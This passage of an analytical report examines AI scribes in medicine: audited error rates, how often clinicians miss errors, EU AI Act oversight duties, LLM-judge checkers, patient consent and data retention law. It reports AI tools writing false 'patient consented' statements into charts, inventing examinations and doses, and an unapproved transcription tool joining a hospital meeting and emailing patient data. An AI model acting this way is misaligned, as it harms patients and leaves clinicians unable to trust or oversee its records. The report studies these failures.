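The share rose from 9.3% to 79.0% because most of the alleged errors are neither clear mistakes nor clearly harmless. For example, most reviewers would want to move text that is under the wrong heading, but it is easy to defend leaving it there, so the panel upheld 4.3% of these cases and the lenient reviewer 88.5%. The panel upheld alleged errors in doses and measurements more often, at 32.2% across the whole census, because reviewers can check them against the transcript. It upheld only 6.1% of alleged omissions from the pass that looked for them, because a sceptic can nearly always argue that a good note need not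 include everything the patient said.

The 31.3% is therefore best read as the share of notes with a failure that is hard to dispute. The clinicians' verdicts on the rejected errors suggest that practising doctors would count more failures. GPT-5.5 alone also flagged about twice as many notes as the panel did under the same strict instruction.

Omissions make up 23.1% of the census findings but 54% to 86% of errors in three earlier audits by human reviewers. Strict counting probably also explains much of this difference. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a clinician review of nearly 13,000 sentences that found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. According to Fox and colleagues, however, the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, while the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences. The two figures therefore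 don't show that omissions are more than twice as common.

### How many errors reviewers miss

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians catch planted errors in AI drafts. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians edited the replies before "sending" them, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the erroneous drafts.

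This was a small experiment, with only four errors and a single hospital system. The physicians also had no real conversation to remember, whereas a doctor checking a visit note has just spoken to the patient. But the drafts were short messages, which should be easier to check than a full note.

A common explanation for such results is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A low catch rate alone can't establish it, because all the physicians saw AI drafts and might have missed the same errors in a colleague's draft. To show the bias, researchers have to compare how people do the same task with and without the machine's wrong suggestion. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which erroneous AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy. It also cites a real deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI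 recommendations reached the final clinical documentation.

Radiologists also miss errors in imaging reports. In a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, twelve readers looked for missing words that could be detected from the report alone. They caught 61.8% on average, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the census. The share of errors a hospital catches by proofreading may therefore vary widely depending on who is on duty. As with the experiment on patient messages, these figures can't show how many of the missed errors automation bias caused.

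Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all work for the vendor whose scribe they evaluated, provide another comparison. Fox and colleagues report that clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the automated reviewer's extra findings may be false alarms, so the clinicians did not necessarily miss errors in three quarters of the flawed notes.

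Clinicians often edit AI-drafted replies to patients, but they don't necessarily check the whole draft for errors when they do. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots nearly all AI-drafted replies needed edits before clinicians sent them. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations in which drafts often missed clinical context. The drafts in the pilots were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so a doctor might shorten a draft and still miss a wrong dose.

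Larger trials have mostly not measured whether clinicians catch errors. A randomised trial of two AI scribes (Lukac et al., 2025) included 48,349 visits with a scribe, but it surveyed physicians about errors instead of auditing notes, so it could not count errors the physicians missed. In July 2026 the US Government Accountability Office still found few independent studies of how accurate AI note-taking tools are.

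### From signature to corrected note

Clinician review can be relied on to catch errors only if the clinician has enough time and access to the source evidence, pays attention to the right sentences, notices what is missing and is free to reject the draft. Vendors and health services often reassure patients that errors are caught because a clinician signs every report, but a signature does not guarantee that these conditions were met.

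Time is the easiest of these to estimate. In an experiment reported in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with their sources, highlighted what was missing and edited the text. Without help from software, they took an average of 11.4 minutes per document. At that speed, 20 documents would take 3 hours and 48 minutes. Some of the summaries in the experiment covered long hospital stays, so checking a note of a short telephone call should take much less time. Still, the doctor in the invented case took only one minute, which was probably not enough to compare the draft with the whole call.

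AI often saves less time than such a check would take. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, which implies that a reply took nearly five minutes without them. Drafts that nobody uses also take up time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that the software at a large New York health system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a response.

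Access to the source evidence matters most when an error is plausible. Atiku and Olakotan collected a comment from a doctor who had seen a married couple together. The wife had been in hospital with an orthopaedic problem, and the husband had recently had a bleed in the gut. The scribe's note attributed both problems to the wife. The doctor thought the note sounded reasonable and recognised the mistake only because they had been in the room. A week later, the doctor might have needed the recording or transcript to spot it.

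Access to the source does not ensure that clinicians catch omissions. In Bedi and colleagues' experiment, clinicians had the source and were looking specifically for missing content, but they highlighted only 50.4% of the important omissions. GPT-5 had labelled which omissions were important, and clinicians don't always agree with its labels or with each other, so disagreement may explain part of the shortfall.

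Fox and colleagues cite a workshop held by the British medicines regulator at which participants warned that clinicians check a product's output less as it proves reliable. Errors are also easy to miss when they look precise. When one patient said that the pain had started yesterday, an AI scribe wrote that it began "mid-morning on August 9, 2026", and a reader could take the date as a sign of accuracy.

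Fox and colleagues report that physicians in the experiment with patient messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This suggests that reviewers are poor at catching errors visible on the page as well as omissions. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* argues that omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements, because the reviewer has to recall what is missing. The experiment doesn't support this, but the reasoning may still hold for long notes.

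Clinicians also need to be free to reject a draft. They often reject drafted patient messages, and the New York clinicians used only 19.4% of them. Ignoring a drafted message is easy if the doctor can type two lines instead, but rejecting a visit note means writing the whole note, often with the next patient waiting.

Asking the software to try again can fix an error, but it may also introduce new problems. Chen and colleagues had AI systems make step-by-step decisions about patients and studied 150 points at which physicians had identified a system's first error. When the researchers only rejected the decision and asked the system to reconsider, it resolved 24.8% of the errors. When they explained the problem and gave the right action with reasons, it resolved 73.6%. However, a new potentially unsafe element appeared in 30.2% of cases after this detailed correction, compared with 19.7% after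 a bare rejection. These were decisions about tests and treatment, so the percentages may not apply to notes. A doctor reviewing a note should probably still say exactly what is wrong and then check the whole new draft.

### Twenty drafts a day

A simple sum shows what these rates could mean for one doctor. Suppose the doctor receives 20 drafts a day, 31.3% of them contain an error, and the doctor fully corrects half of the flawed ones:

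flawed notes signed = 20 × 0.313 × (1 − 0.5) = 3.1

So about six drafts a day contain an error, and the doctor signs about three flawed notes. At the lower census rate of 24.8%, the doctor signs 2.5 flawed notes a day. If the doctor corrects only a third of the flawed drafts, as the physicians did with the patient messages, the number signed at the 31.3% rate rises to 4.2 a day.

Correcting half of the flawed notes is harder than catching half of the errors, because some notes contain several. The census found about 265 distinct errors in 177 notes, an average of 1.5 per note. Suppose half of the flawed notes have one error and half have two, and the doctor has an even chance of catching each error. The doctor would fully correct half of the notes with one error but only a quarter of those with two, which is 37.5% of all flawed notes. The doctor would then sign 3.9 notes a day that still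 contain errors.

Better software may also help less than expected. If a vendor halves the share of flawed drafts, the doctor receives about three a day instead of six. But if the doctor comes to trust the scribe and now corrects only a quarter of them, 2.3 flawed notes a day still enter the record, which is only a quarter fewer than before.

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the census consultations were mostly acted or scripted and the researchers chose the mixture. In the recorded British consultations, 43.4% of notes had an error, compared with fewer than 20% in the scenarios the researchers wrote. Many of the errors would also cause no harm, because a colleague would ask the patient again or nobody would use the wrong detail.

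### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer must build suitable measures into the product, identify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both. As appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

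- understand its capabilities and limits well enough to spot malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

If an AI scribe counts as high-risk, these duties would help with some of the errors in the telephone case. The vendor would have to disclose a known tendency to invent examinations, and the doctor would need an easy way to discard the draft. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time, but a practice that gives its doctors no time to check drafts would struggle to show that it supports them.

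Even if a vendor showed a warning about automation bias above every draft, doctors who understood the bias could still miss the wrong ramipril dose. Chen and colleagues cite research warning that oversight rules can give false comfort if nobody designs the human's intervention to work. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, but it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator could reasonably ask a vendor for evidence that reviewers find errors in its drafts.

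British rules rely on review even more directly. Under July 2026 guidance from the medicines regulator, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Fox and colleagues point out that this classification depends on that review. The guidance appears to conflict with NHS England's view that such software is likely to be a device. NHS England requires organisations adopting a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and audit their own notes. The supplier's rate covers errors in drafts, so only an audit that compares signed notes with the source could show how many errors clinicians miss.

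### Highlighting doubtful passages

Software can direct a reviewer to the passages most likely to need attention. Bedi and colleagues' system puts red flags on summary sentences that the source may not support, and blue flags on source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary.

For the blue flags, a language model scores each source sentence for importance and for how likely the summary is to have left it out. The system flags the sentence only if both scores reach their thresholds. In the telephone call, "I've been feeling dizzy" should reach both. Holiday plans would score too low on importance, and the potassium result would score too low on omission because the note already includes it.

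The researchers set the thresholds using documents in which GPT-5 had already labelled the omissions. For each document they calculated

loss = important omissions without a flag ÷ all important omissions

and they chose thresholds that keep the average loss to 15% or less, with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers the average over many similar documents, so a particular note can do much worse. It also depends on GPT-5's labels.

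To keep the loss this low, the system has to highlight many source sentences. It highlighted 29% of them for conversations between doctors and patients, 62% for summaries of hospital stays and 66% for discharge summaries. At the two higher rates, highlighting hardly narrows the search.

In the trial, three clinicians completed 75 reviews, 37 of them with the software's flags. The share of important omissions marked by either the clinician or the software rose from 50.4% without the flags to 79.0% with them, and the average review still took about 11 minutes. But the 79.0% includes flags that the clinicians may have ignored. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

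The edited summaries are a better test, and they show no such benefit. In an automated check, omissions fell by similar amounts with and without the flags, and clinicians corrected flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates. The trial was small, and no clinician scored the final texts. The trial is good evidence that software can show reviewers missing facts, but not that this improves the finished document.

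### Forced checks and protected time

Another approach is to have the clinician confirm the riskiest details one by one. Fox and colleagues recommend reading five things closely before signing: allergies and medicines, examinations, the patient's name and sex, the diagnosis the doctor stated, and plans that the note records as already done. The corresponding groups in the census contain 345 of the 618 findings, or 56%, so even perfect checks of all five would leave the other 44%. The researchers did not test whether such a list helps clinicians catch more errors.

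For the telephone call, a prompt to compare every dose with the transcript could expose the ramipril error if the transcript has the right dose. A question about examinations should expose the invented examination. None of the five lists includes the missing dizziness. Doctors can click through these prompts as easily as through a forced attestation, so practices should reserve them for details that are dangerous and quick to verify.

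Software can prevent some errors without a human check. For example, it usually has a record that a consultation took place by telephone, so it could leave the examination section empty unless the doctor fills it in. This is more dependable than relying on a tired reader to notice a reported examination that could not have happened.

Protected time for checking has the clearest drawback. If a reasonable check takes three minutes, checking 20 drafts a day takes an hour, which could easily use up all the time the scribe saves. A practice that fills the saved time with extra appointments can't also use it for checking. Protected time also doesn't guarantee that clinicians will catch errors. In Bedi and colleagues' trial, clinicians spent 11 minutes on each document and still missed half of the omissions. Protected time probably works best together with easy access to the source and a short list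 of things to compare.

### Software that checks the draft

A second AI model, which developers call an "LLM judge", can check the draft against the transcript and flag problems before the doctor sees the draft. Fox and colleagues tested how well these judges detect omissions, using 500 pairs of notes. In each pair, one note was as complete as the researchers could make it, and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered.

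The researchers measured how often the judge gave the flawed note a lower score than its twin:

score = (pairs in the right order + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

Across eight designs, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Guessing would score 0.5. In practice, the judge's task is harder because it has no correct version of the note to compare with. The best design that used a numerical scale flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, barely better than flagging notes at random.

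Omissions are probably harder to detect because a judge can compare a wrong sentence with the transcript, but an omission leaves no sentence to check. Composo's own checker had an instruction that omissions are not errors, but deleting it did not improve detection. Explicitly asking the checker to report omissions helped, but it still caught only about a quarter of them and flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

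A different procedure worked better. The model first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks the note for each one. This replaces the general question "is anything missing?" with specific ones such as "does the note mention dizziness?". One version runs these steps separately and can name the missing fact. It flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. Another version does everything in one request at about a tenth of the cost. It flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes.

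These rates did not carry over to notes from the three commercial scribes. The single-request version flagged 85.1% of notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of notes in which the census had found no error. A doctor with 20 drafts a day, about three of them with an omission, would see about ten flagged, including seven or eight without a confirmed omission. Some of these alarms may be justified, because the census panel was strict. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the checker flagged 25.3% of notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of those with no error found. The doctor would then see about two flagged drafts a day, one of them with a confirmed omission, and more than two other omissions would go unflagged.

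Both versions did poorly when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. If the scribe left the dizziness out of the history but wrote "return if dizziness worsens" in the plan, the checker would probably treat the fact as present. Checkers that work from a list of facts are also worse than ordinary judges at spotting invented details, since an invented ankle examination is not on the list. A practice would need both kinds of checker to cover the draft note of the telephone call.

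Even then, the doctor has to know that a draft without flags may still have omissions, because the checker misses most of them. A doctor who assumes nothing is missing may stop looking for them.

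## Consent: what patients agree to and how it is recorded

The draft of the invented telephone call ends with "patient consented to recording". Even if this is true, a reader cannot tell from it whether the patient knew that an outside company would process the call, or agreed to let that company use the call to train its next model. At least five permissions are involved, and a patient might reasonably give some and refuse others.

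### Five permissions

Some permissions need an explicit act, such as saying yes or signing a form. Others need only notice, which means telling patients what will happen without asking for an answer.

| Permission | In the telephone case | What usually suffices |
|---|---|---|
| To treat the patient | Discussing the potassium result and the ramipril | Taking part in the appointment; explicit agreement for riskier treatment |
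| To record | Capturing the audio of the call | An explicit yes in some places, notice in others |
| To process data for the report | Sending the audio to the vendor, which transcribes it and drafts the note | Notice, under both HIPAA and the GDPR |
| To use AI in care | Software proposes a change of dose | Notice in Texas if the AI is used for diagnosis; informed consent under some professional rules |
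| To reuse data for training | The vendor improves its model with the call | An explicit yes, at least if the data can identify the patient |

Patients' comfort with AI varies with the task. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who had experience of AI scribes. Of these, 63.1% were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, 42.7% with it helping to plan treatment and 30.1% with it helping to diagnose.

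Patients who agree to a scribe may still object to its vendor having their data. In the same survey, 84 patients (81.6%) agreed to the scribe's use after reading a brief description of it, but 61 (59.2%) did not want the vendor to have their data. If everyone answered both questions, at least 42 patients agreed to the scribe but objected to this data sharing, which is unavoidable when a scribe runs on outside servers.

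AI training is the use of their information that patients are least likely to expect. *Beyond human ears* points out that people who describe a health problem to get help may not expect a company to develop products from what they said. Scassa writes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that Ontario's health privacy law requires express consent before a provider shares patient information to train another company's AI. This rule still applies after names and numbers are removed if someone could foreseeably identify the patient. HIPAA is less strict, because a vendor may de-identify the data to HIPAA's standard if its contract with the care provider allows it, and HIPAA then no longer restricts their use.

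### HIPAA and the law on recording

HIPAA permits many uses and disclosures of health information for treatment, payment and health care operations. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* explains that it is therefore not a general consent rule for AI scribes. Requiring a signed authorization every time a laboratory sent a result to a ward would badly slow care, and writing the note is equally part of treatment. The vendor may handle the information under its business associate agreement.

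States can add stricter rules. Since November 2025, New Mexico has required counsellors and therapists who use AI in their practice to address informed consent and let clients opt out.

Recording laws are separate from HIPAA and protect private conversations whether or not they concern health. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, so the doctor's agreement may be enough. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. A patient recorded there without consent can claim $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damage, whichever is greater. A doctor who telephones a patient in another state may have to follow the stricter state's rule.

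Courts are still working out how these laws apply to AI vendors. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, describe two rulings on business telephone calls. In November 2025, a federal court in California let a case proceed against Invoca, whose software analyses customers' calls. The court considered it enough that Invoca was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics. It held that transcription was part of the telephone company's ordinary business, which the federal act exempts.

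The California ruling connects two of the five permissions. If a scribe vendor can use recordings to improve its products, a court may be more likely to treat the vendor as an eavesdropper than as the doctor's tool. A contract that forbids this use could therefore protect the practice as well as the patient.

### Why consent is rarely the GDPR basis for a medical record

Under the GDPR, a care provider needs a legal basis for handling personal data and must meet a further condition for health data. Consent can satisfy both requirements, but it suits medical records poorly because it is valid only if patients give it freely and can withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Patients who need treatment are hardly free to refuse a record, and doctors usually have a duty to keep one. If a provider relied on consent, a patient could withdraw it and remove the provider's basis for keeping a record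 of a drug it had prescribed, such as ramipril.

Providers therefore usually rely on a legal obligation or a task in the public interest (Article 6 of the GDPR), together with the condition for health care in Article 9(2)(h). These grounds justify the note more easily than the audio, because they cover only necessary processing and doctors have long written notes without recording anyone. A practice can argue that "necessary" doesn't mean indispensable, but it should be able to explain why it needs the recording. National law may also require consent to record, whatever the GDPR basis. In Germany, for example, recording someone's private speech without authority is a criminal offence.

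Article 13 still requires the practice to tell patients who controls their data, for what purpose and on what legal basis, who receives the data, whether the data leave the EU, how long the practice keeps them and what rights patients have. Training the vendor's model is a different purpose, so the legal basis for writing the note doesn't automatically cover it.

### Posters, signatures and the right to refuse

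Official guidance on AI scribes ranges from a poster to a signature, as Atiku found in comparing the documents.

| Issuer | Position |
|---|---|
| Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care | Practices can tell patients through waiting-room posters, registration forms and booking information |
| NHS England | Organisations should be transparent about how they use and share information |
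| Saskatchewan's privacy commissioner | Organisations should have a protocol for obtaining and documenting express written consent |
| Medical Council of New Zealand | Doctors need informed consent to record a consultation with AI |
| Ontario's privacy commissioner | Patients who refuse or withdraw must receive the "same or similar level of care" |

A poster is cheap and doesn't use up appointment time, but it leaves no evidence that a particular patient saw it, and the patient in the telephone case never entered the waiting room. Written consent provides that evidence, although patients may sign without reading.

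More information also leads to more refusals. In the New York survey, agreement fell from 81.6% to 55.3% when the description included details of the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement. Lawrence and colleagues also cite a report from Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when clinics used standard signs or spoken explanations. The survey respondents were mostly young and well educated, and answering a survey is easier than refusing a doctor in person. One physician in New York asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Kaiser's low figure may partly reflect patients who missed the sign or did not feel able to object.

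A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would have at most one refusal every two weeks at Kaiser's rate. At the survey's rates, the doctor would have nearly four a day if patients were given the brief description and nine if they were given the full one. Saskatchewan's checklist covers whether staff are available to write notes for patients who refuse, but Atiku found that few documents assign this work or adjust appointment times, so it will usually fall to the doctor.

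This makes Ontario's rule harder to follow than it sounds. If the practice has filled the time its scribe saves with extra appointments, a patient who refuses gets a doctor who is typing and running late. To offer that patient a similar level of care, the practice would need spare time in the schedule or a person to take notes. Otherwise, doctors have a reason to present the scribe in a way that discourages refusal.

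Asking patients for consent also takes time. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area. One estimated that explaining the scribe to a new patient took two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute appointment. The same doctor did not feel able to answer every question about where the data went.

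Lawrence and colleagues propose asking for consent in two steps. Patients would receive the details before the visit, for example through the patient portal, and then confirm or change their decision at the visit. They could also accept the scribe for routine visits but refuse it for mental health visits. This seems the best compromise, because it moves the long explanation out of the appointment and lets patients refuse without the doctor watching.

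The option to refuse for some topics matters because patients who agree may still hold back. In the survey, 35.0% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if a scribe was listening, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illicit activity. Mental health staff at Kaiser have called for more safeguards on recording visits, according to CapRadio's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026).

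### The Sharp HealthCare suit

On 26 November 2025, a patient, Jose Saucedo, filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a large health system in San Diego. In April, the vendor Abridge (2025) had announced that Sharp was introducing Abridge's AI scribe across the organisation. The suit is one of the first known cases of its kind, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*.

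Saucedo alleges that a Sharp clinic recorded a July appointment without telling him, and that he found out only by reading his notes. The complaint alleges that the software automatically added statements to patients' charts saying they "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when this had not happened (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). It also alleges that the clinic apologised, acknowledged the recording and told Saucedo that the audio could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

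The suit seeks damages, corrected records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, according to an estimate in the suit. At $5,000 each, damages would come to $500 million, though a court would first have to certify the class and find that Sharp had broken the law.

Sharp told Sisson in *Does AI belong in the exam room?* that patient safety and privacy were its top priorities but it could not comment on pending litigation. In May 2026, Farley and Saladrigas still listed the suit as one to follow and reported no ruling. They also listed *Stewart v. Kurien*, another California suit alleging false consent statements in notes.

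Other suits followed in 2026:

- In April, three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in California. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that the patients received no clear notice that Abridge's software would record their visits and send the audio to outside systems.
- In November, O’Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office*, reported a class action alleging that health care providers' use of AI breaks Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.
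- Later that month, Van Alstin (2026), in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reported a suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. A parent alleges that nobody disclosed the recording, and that Abridge used patients' conversations to improve its products. The hospital "strongly" disputes the allegations.

The California complaints also rely on the state's medical confidentiality law, which generally requires a patient's authorization before a provider discloses medical information. Hospitals can reply that the law has an exception for companies that process medical data on a provider's behalf. It is less clear whether this exception covers a vendor that also trains its models on the data.

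### Where "patient consented" comes from

The sentence "patient consented to recording" needs a provenance record as much as a drug dose does. It is evidence of consent only if it comes from a doctor who asked the patient, and the patient said yes. It may instead come from a template or from a language model imitating similar notes.

The law firm Fisher Phillips advises businesses to turn off automatic consent statements, require manual confirmation and record consent separately from the documentation fields. This is good advice for care providers because a person then has to act before the record shows consent, although a hurried doctor can still tick the box without asking the patient.

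Using the recording as evidence of consent creates a timing problem. If the doctor asks before starting the scribe, the recording doesn't contain the patient's answer. If the scribe is already running, it records the patient before they have agreed. A simple solution is to ask first, start the scribe once the patient agrees, and then confirm the answer aloud: "You've agreed that I can record this call, is that right?"

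The patient may not be able to obtain the recording. AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports a Washington judge's ruling that such audio serves administrative purposes and is like handwritten notes. The audio may also no longer exist. If the vendor deleted Saucedo's recording after about a month, it was gone long before the suit, unless someone preserved it.

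### A recorder nobody had approved

In September 2024, the transcription tool Otter.ai recorded a meeting about liver patients at an Ontario hospital without the consent of anyone there. The hospital had not approved the tool, which is a general-purpose product. A doctor who had left the hospital in 2023 installed it on a personal device and gave it access to a calendar. The hospital was still sending invitations to the doctor's personal email address, so the software found the link and joined the meeting even though the doctor did not attend.

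Otter.ai then emailed a summary and a link to the full transcript to all 65 people on the invitation list, which still included the former doctor. The transcript contained the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients. McCarthy Tétrault's *AI Scribes and Privacy Risks* (2026) notes that the hospital discovered the breach only because of this email. The hospital asked the recipients to delete the material, but 12 of them had not confirmed doing so, according to Scassa.

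A better consent form would not have prevented this, because the patients were absent and nobody in the meeting knew to ask for their consent. Ontario's privacy commissioner recommended that the hospital revoke departing staff's access immediately and use a virtual lobby, where a host admits each participant. The commissioner also told the hospital to ask Otter.ai directly for deletion, instead of relying on the former doctor's request.

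### What a consent record should contain

A sound consent record lets someone who wasn't present tell what the patient agreed to and when. The entries below are invented examples for cases where the doctor did ask for consent.

| Field | Entry for the telephone call |
|---|---|
| Patient, and who answered | Patient answered in person |
| Permissions | Recording: yes. Drafting the note: informed. AI advice on treatment: not used. Training: no |
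| Information given | Telephone script, version 3, in English |
| Who asked, and how | The doctor, aloud |
| Time of the answer | 11 March, 13:58 |
| Start of recording | 11 March, 13:59 |
| Other people present | None |
| Changes or withdrawal | None |
| Evidence | Confirmation in the first ten seconds of the recording |
| Origin of this entry | Entered by the doctor, not by a template |

The version of the script matters because patients consent only to what they heard. Sisson quotes sample wording from Abridge in which the doctor mentions "a tool that records our conversation" to help write the note. The wording does not mention AI, an outside company, storage or training, so a patient who agrees has not consented to any reuse of the data.

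If the consent entry is timed at 14:12, when the software finished the draft, it probably came from the drafting step and not from a conversation before the recording.

**Other people.** In a state that requires everyone's consent, the patient can't agree on behalf of a relative. UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it asks for written consent once a year and for spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. If the patient's daughter joined the call on speakerphone at 14:03, the doctor would have to pause the scribe and ask her too. Her presence could also affect the note's accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' study, a man accompanied by his wife mentioned that her leg hurt too, and the scribe put this in his note.

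**Withdrawal during the visit.** Doctors in the same study described patients who agreed to the scribe and later asked for it to be turned off. One patient still objected after the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the patient did not want anyone else to form an opinion or write a note about him. The record should therefore show when the recording stopped, whether the software may still draft from the earlier part, and what happened to the audio. Whether the provider must erase what it already holds is a separate question from stopping the scribe.

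A partial recording can also produce a misleading note. If the patient withdrew consent at 14:04 and mentioned the dizziness at 14:06, the software could not include it. The draft should mark where the recording ended, so the doctor knows to write up the rest of the call by hand.

**Patients who can't decide.** One junior doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* pointed out that some patients on a ward probably lack the capacity to consent, for example because of dementia or delirium. For these patients, the consent record should show who decided and with what authority. Delirium can clear within days, so staff should ask the patient again once they recover. If nobody has the authority to agree to the recording, the doctor can write the note without the AI scribe.

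## What HIPAA and GDPR require to be kept or deleted

After the hypothetical telephone call, the practice and its vendor hold a recording, a transcript, an unsigned draft, a signed note and several logs. The vendor may plan to delete the recording within a month, while the practice may prefer to keep everything in case the patient complains. HIPAA largely leaves this choice to state law and contracts. Under the GDPR, the practice needs a reason to hold each item and must delete it once that reason no longer applies.

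### HIPAA sets no period for medical records

HHS confirms in its guidance that the Privacy Rule sets no retention period for medical records and that state law generally does. Physicians must keep records for at least six years in New York and for seven years after the last treatment in Texas. Massachusetts hospitals must keep theirs for 20 years. Many states have longer periods for children's records.

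Payers also set retention periods. Medicare requires hospitals to keep medical records for at least five years (42 CFR 482.24(b)(1)), and providers in Medicare's managed care plans, which private insurers run, generally have to keep them for ten. A provider covered by several rules has to follow the one with the longest period. A Texas physician whose patient was in one of these plans would keep the ramipril note for ten years instead of seven.

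Most of these rules predate AI scribes and do not mention recordings or transcripts, so a provider's own policy on what belongs in the chart matters a great deal. A practice that files the transcript in the chart will probably have to keep it for as long as the note, but if the transcript stays unfiled on the vendor's server, the practice can argue that it was only working material.

HIPAA imposes no general duty to delete health information either. Its "minimum necessary" standard limits how much information an organisation uses, discloses or requests, but not how long the organisation stores it. The provider must protect the information while holding it and dispose of it securely. A vendor could therefore keep the audio of the call for years without breaching HIPAA if its contract with the practice allowed this.

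### Does the six-year rule cover audit logs?

Under 45 CFR 164.316(b)(2), HIPAA requires care providers and their vendors to keep Security Rule documentation for six years from the day they created it or the day it was last in effect, whichever is later. This covers their security policies and a written record of any "action, activity or assessment" that the Rule requires them to document. A logging policy that a practice adopted in 2020 and replaced in 2026 must stay on file until 2032.

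HIPAA's six-year retention rule is better read as covering the logging policy and incident reports, but not the millions of raw audit log entries behind them. Compliance advisers often apply it to those entries too, arguing that the Security Rule requires systems to record activity and that a log is a written record. But the six-year rule applies only where the Security Rule requires documentation, and the audit controls standard doesn't use that word. Where HHS wanted a document, it asked for one explicitly, as with security incidents and their outcomes. If an incident report relies on certain log entries, the practice should keep those entries with it.

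Organisations still have practical reasons to keep logs for six years. HHS can seek a civil penalty up to six years after a violation, and an organisation without logs may struggle to defend itself. The main argument against keeping them that long is storage. At the rate of Noori and colleagues' Bern pilot, a single warning system would produce about 4.3 million records over six years.

This uncertainty affects AI event records most. After the patient's fall, the practice might learn that the vendor had deleted the record of the ramipril draft after 90 days, probably without breaking any HIPAA rule.

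### Audio, transcripts and drafts in the designated record set

Patients' rights under HIPAA to see and correct their information apply to the **designated record set**. For a care provider, this means medical and billing records about individuals and any other records the provider uses, even in part, to make decisions about individuals (45 CFR 164.501). Records that meet this definition are included even if a vendor holds them for the provider or the provider doesn't call them part of the chart.

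The signed note is clearly inside the set. The other items depend mostly on how the practice uses them.

| Item | In the designated record set? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Signed note | Yes | It is a medical record |
| Unsigned draft | Probably not, unless someone treats the patient from it | A draft that nobody acts on informs no decision |
| Transcript | Arguable | The case is stronger if the doctor uses it to settle the dose |
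| Audio | Arguable, but weaker if nobody replays it | The software used it, but the doctor may never have |
| Access log | Probably not | The practice uses it for security, not for decisions about the patient |
| AI event record | Probably not | Its purpose is to monitor the software, though it may contain a copy of the transcript |

The Washington judge who denied patients access to ambient recordings compared the audio to a doctor's handwritten notes. The comparison works well if the software deletes the audio after writing the draft, but less well if the practice keeps it so that doctors can check doses against it, because the recording then affects what the patient takes.

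HHS guidance on genetic tests also favours patients, because it lets them obtain the gene variant data a laboratory generated as well as the finished test report. A patient could argue by analogy that the transcript is the data behind the note. The practice could reply that gene variants are test results in their own right, while a transcript is only a step towards the note. Both positions are reasonable. To avoid the dispute, a practice can decide in advance to treat any transcript it keeps as part of the designated record set.

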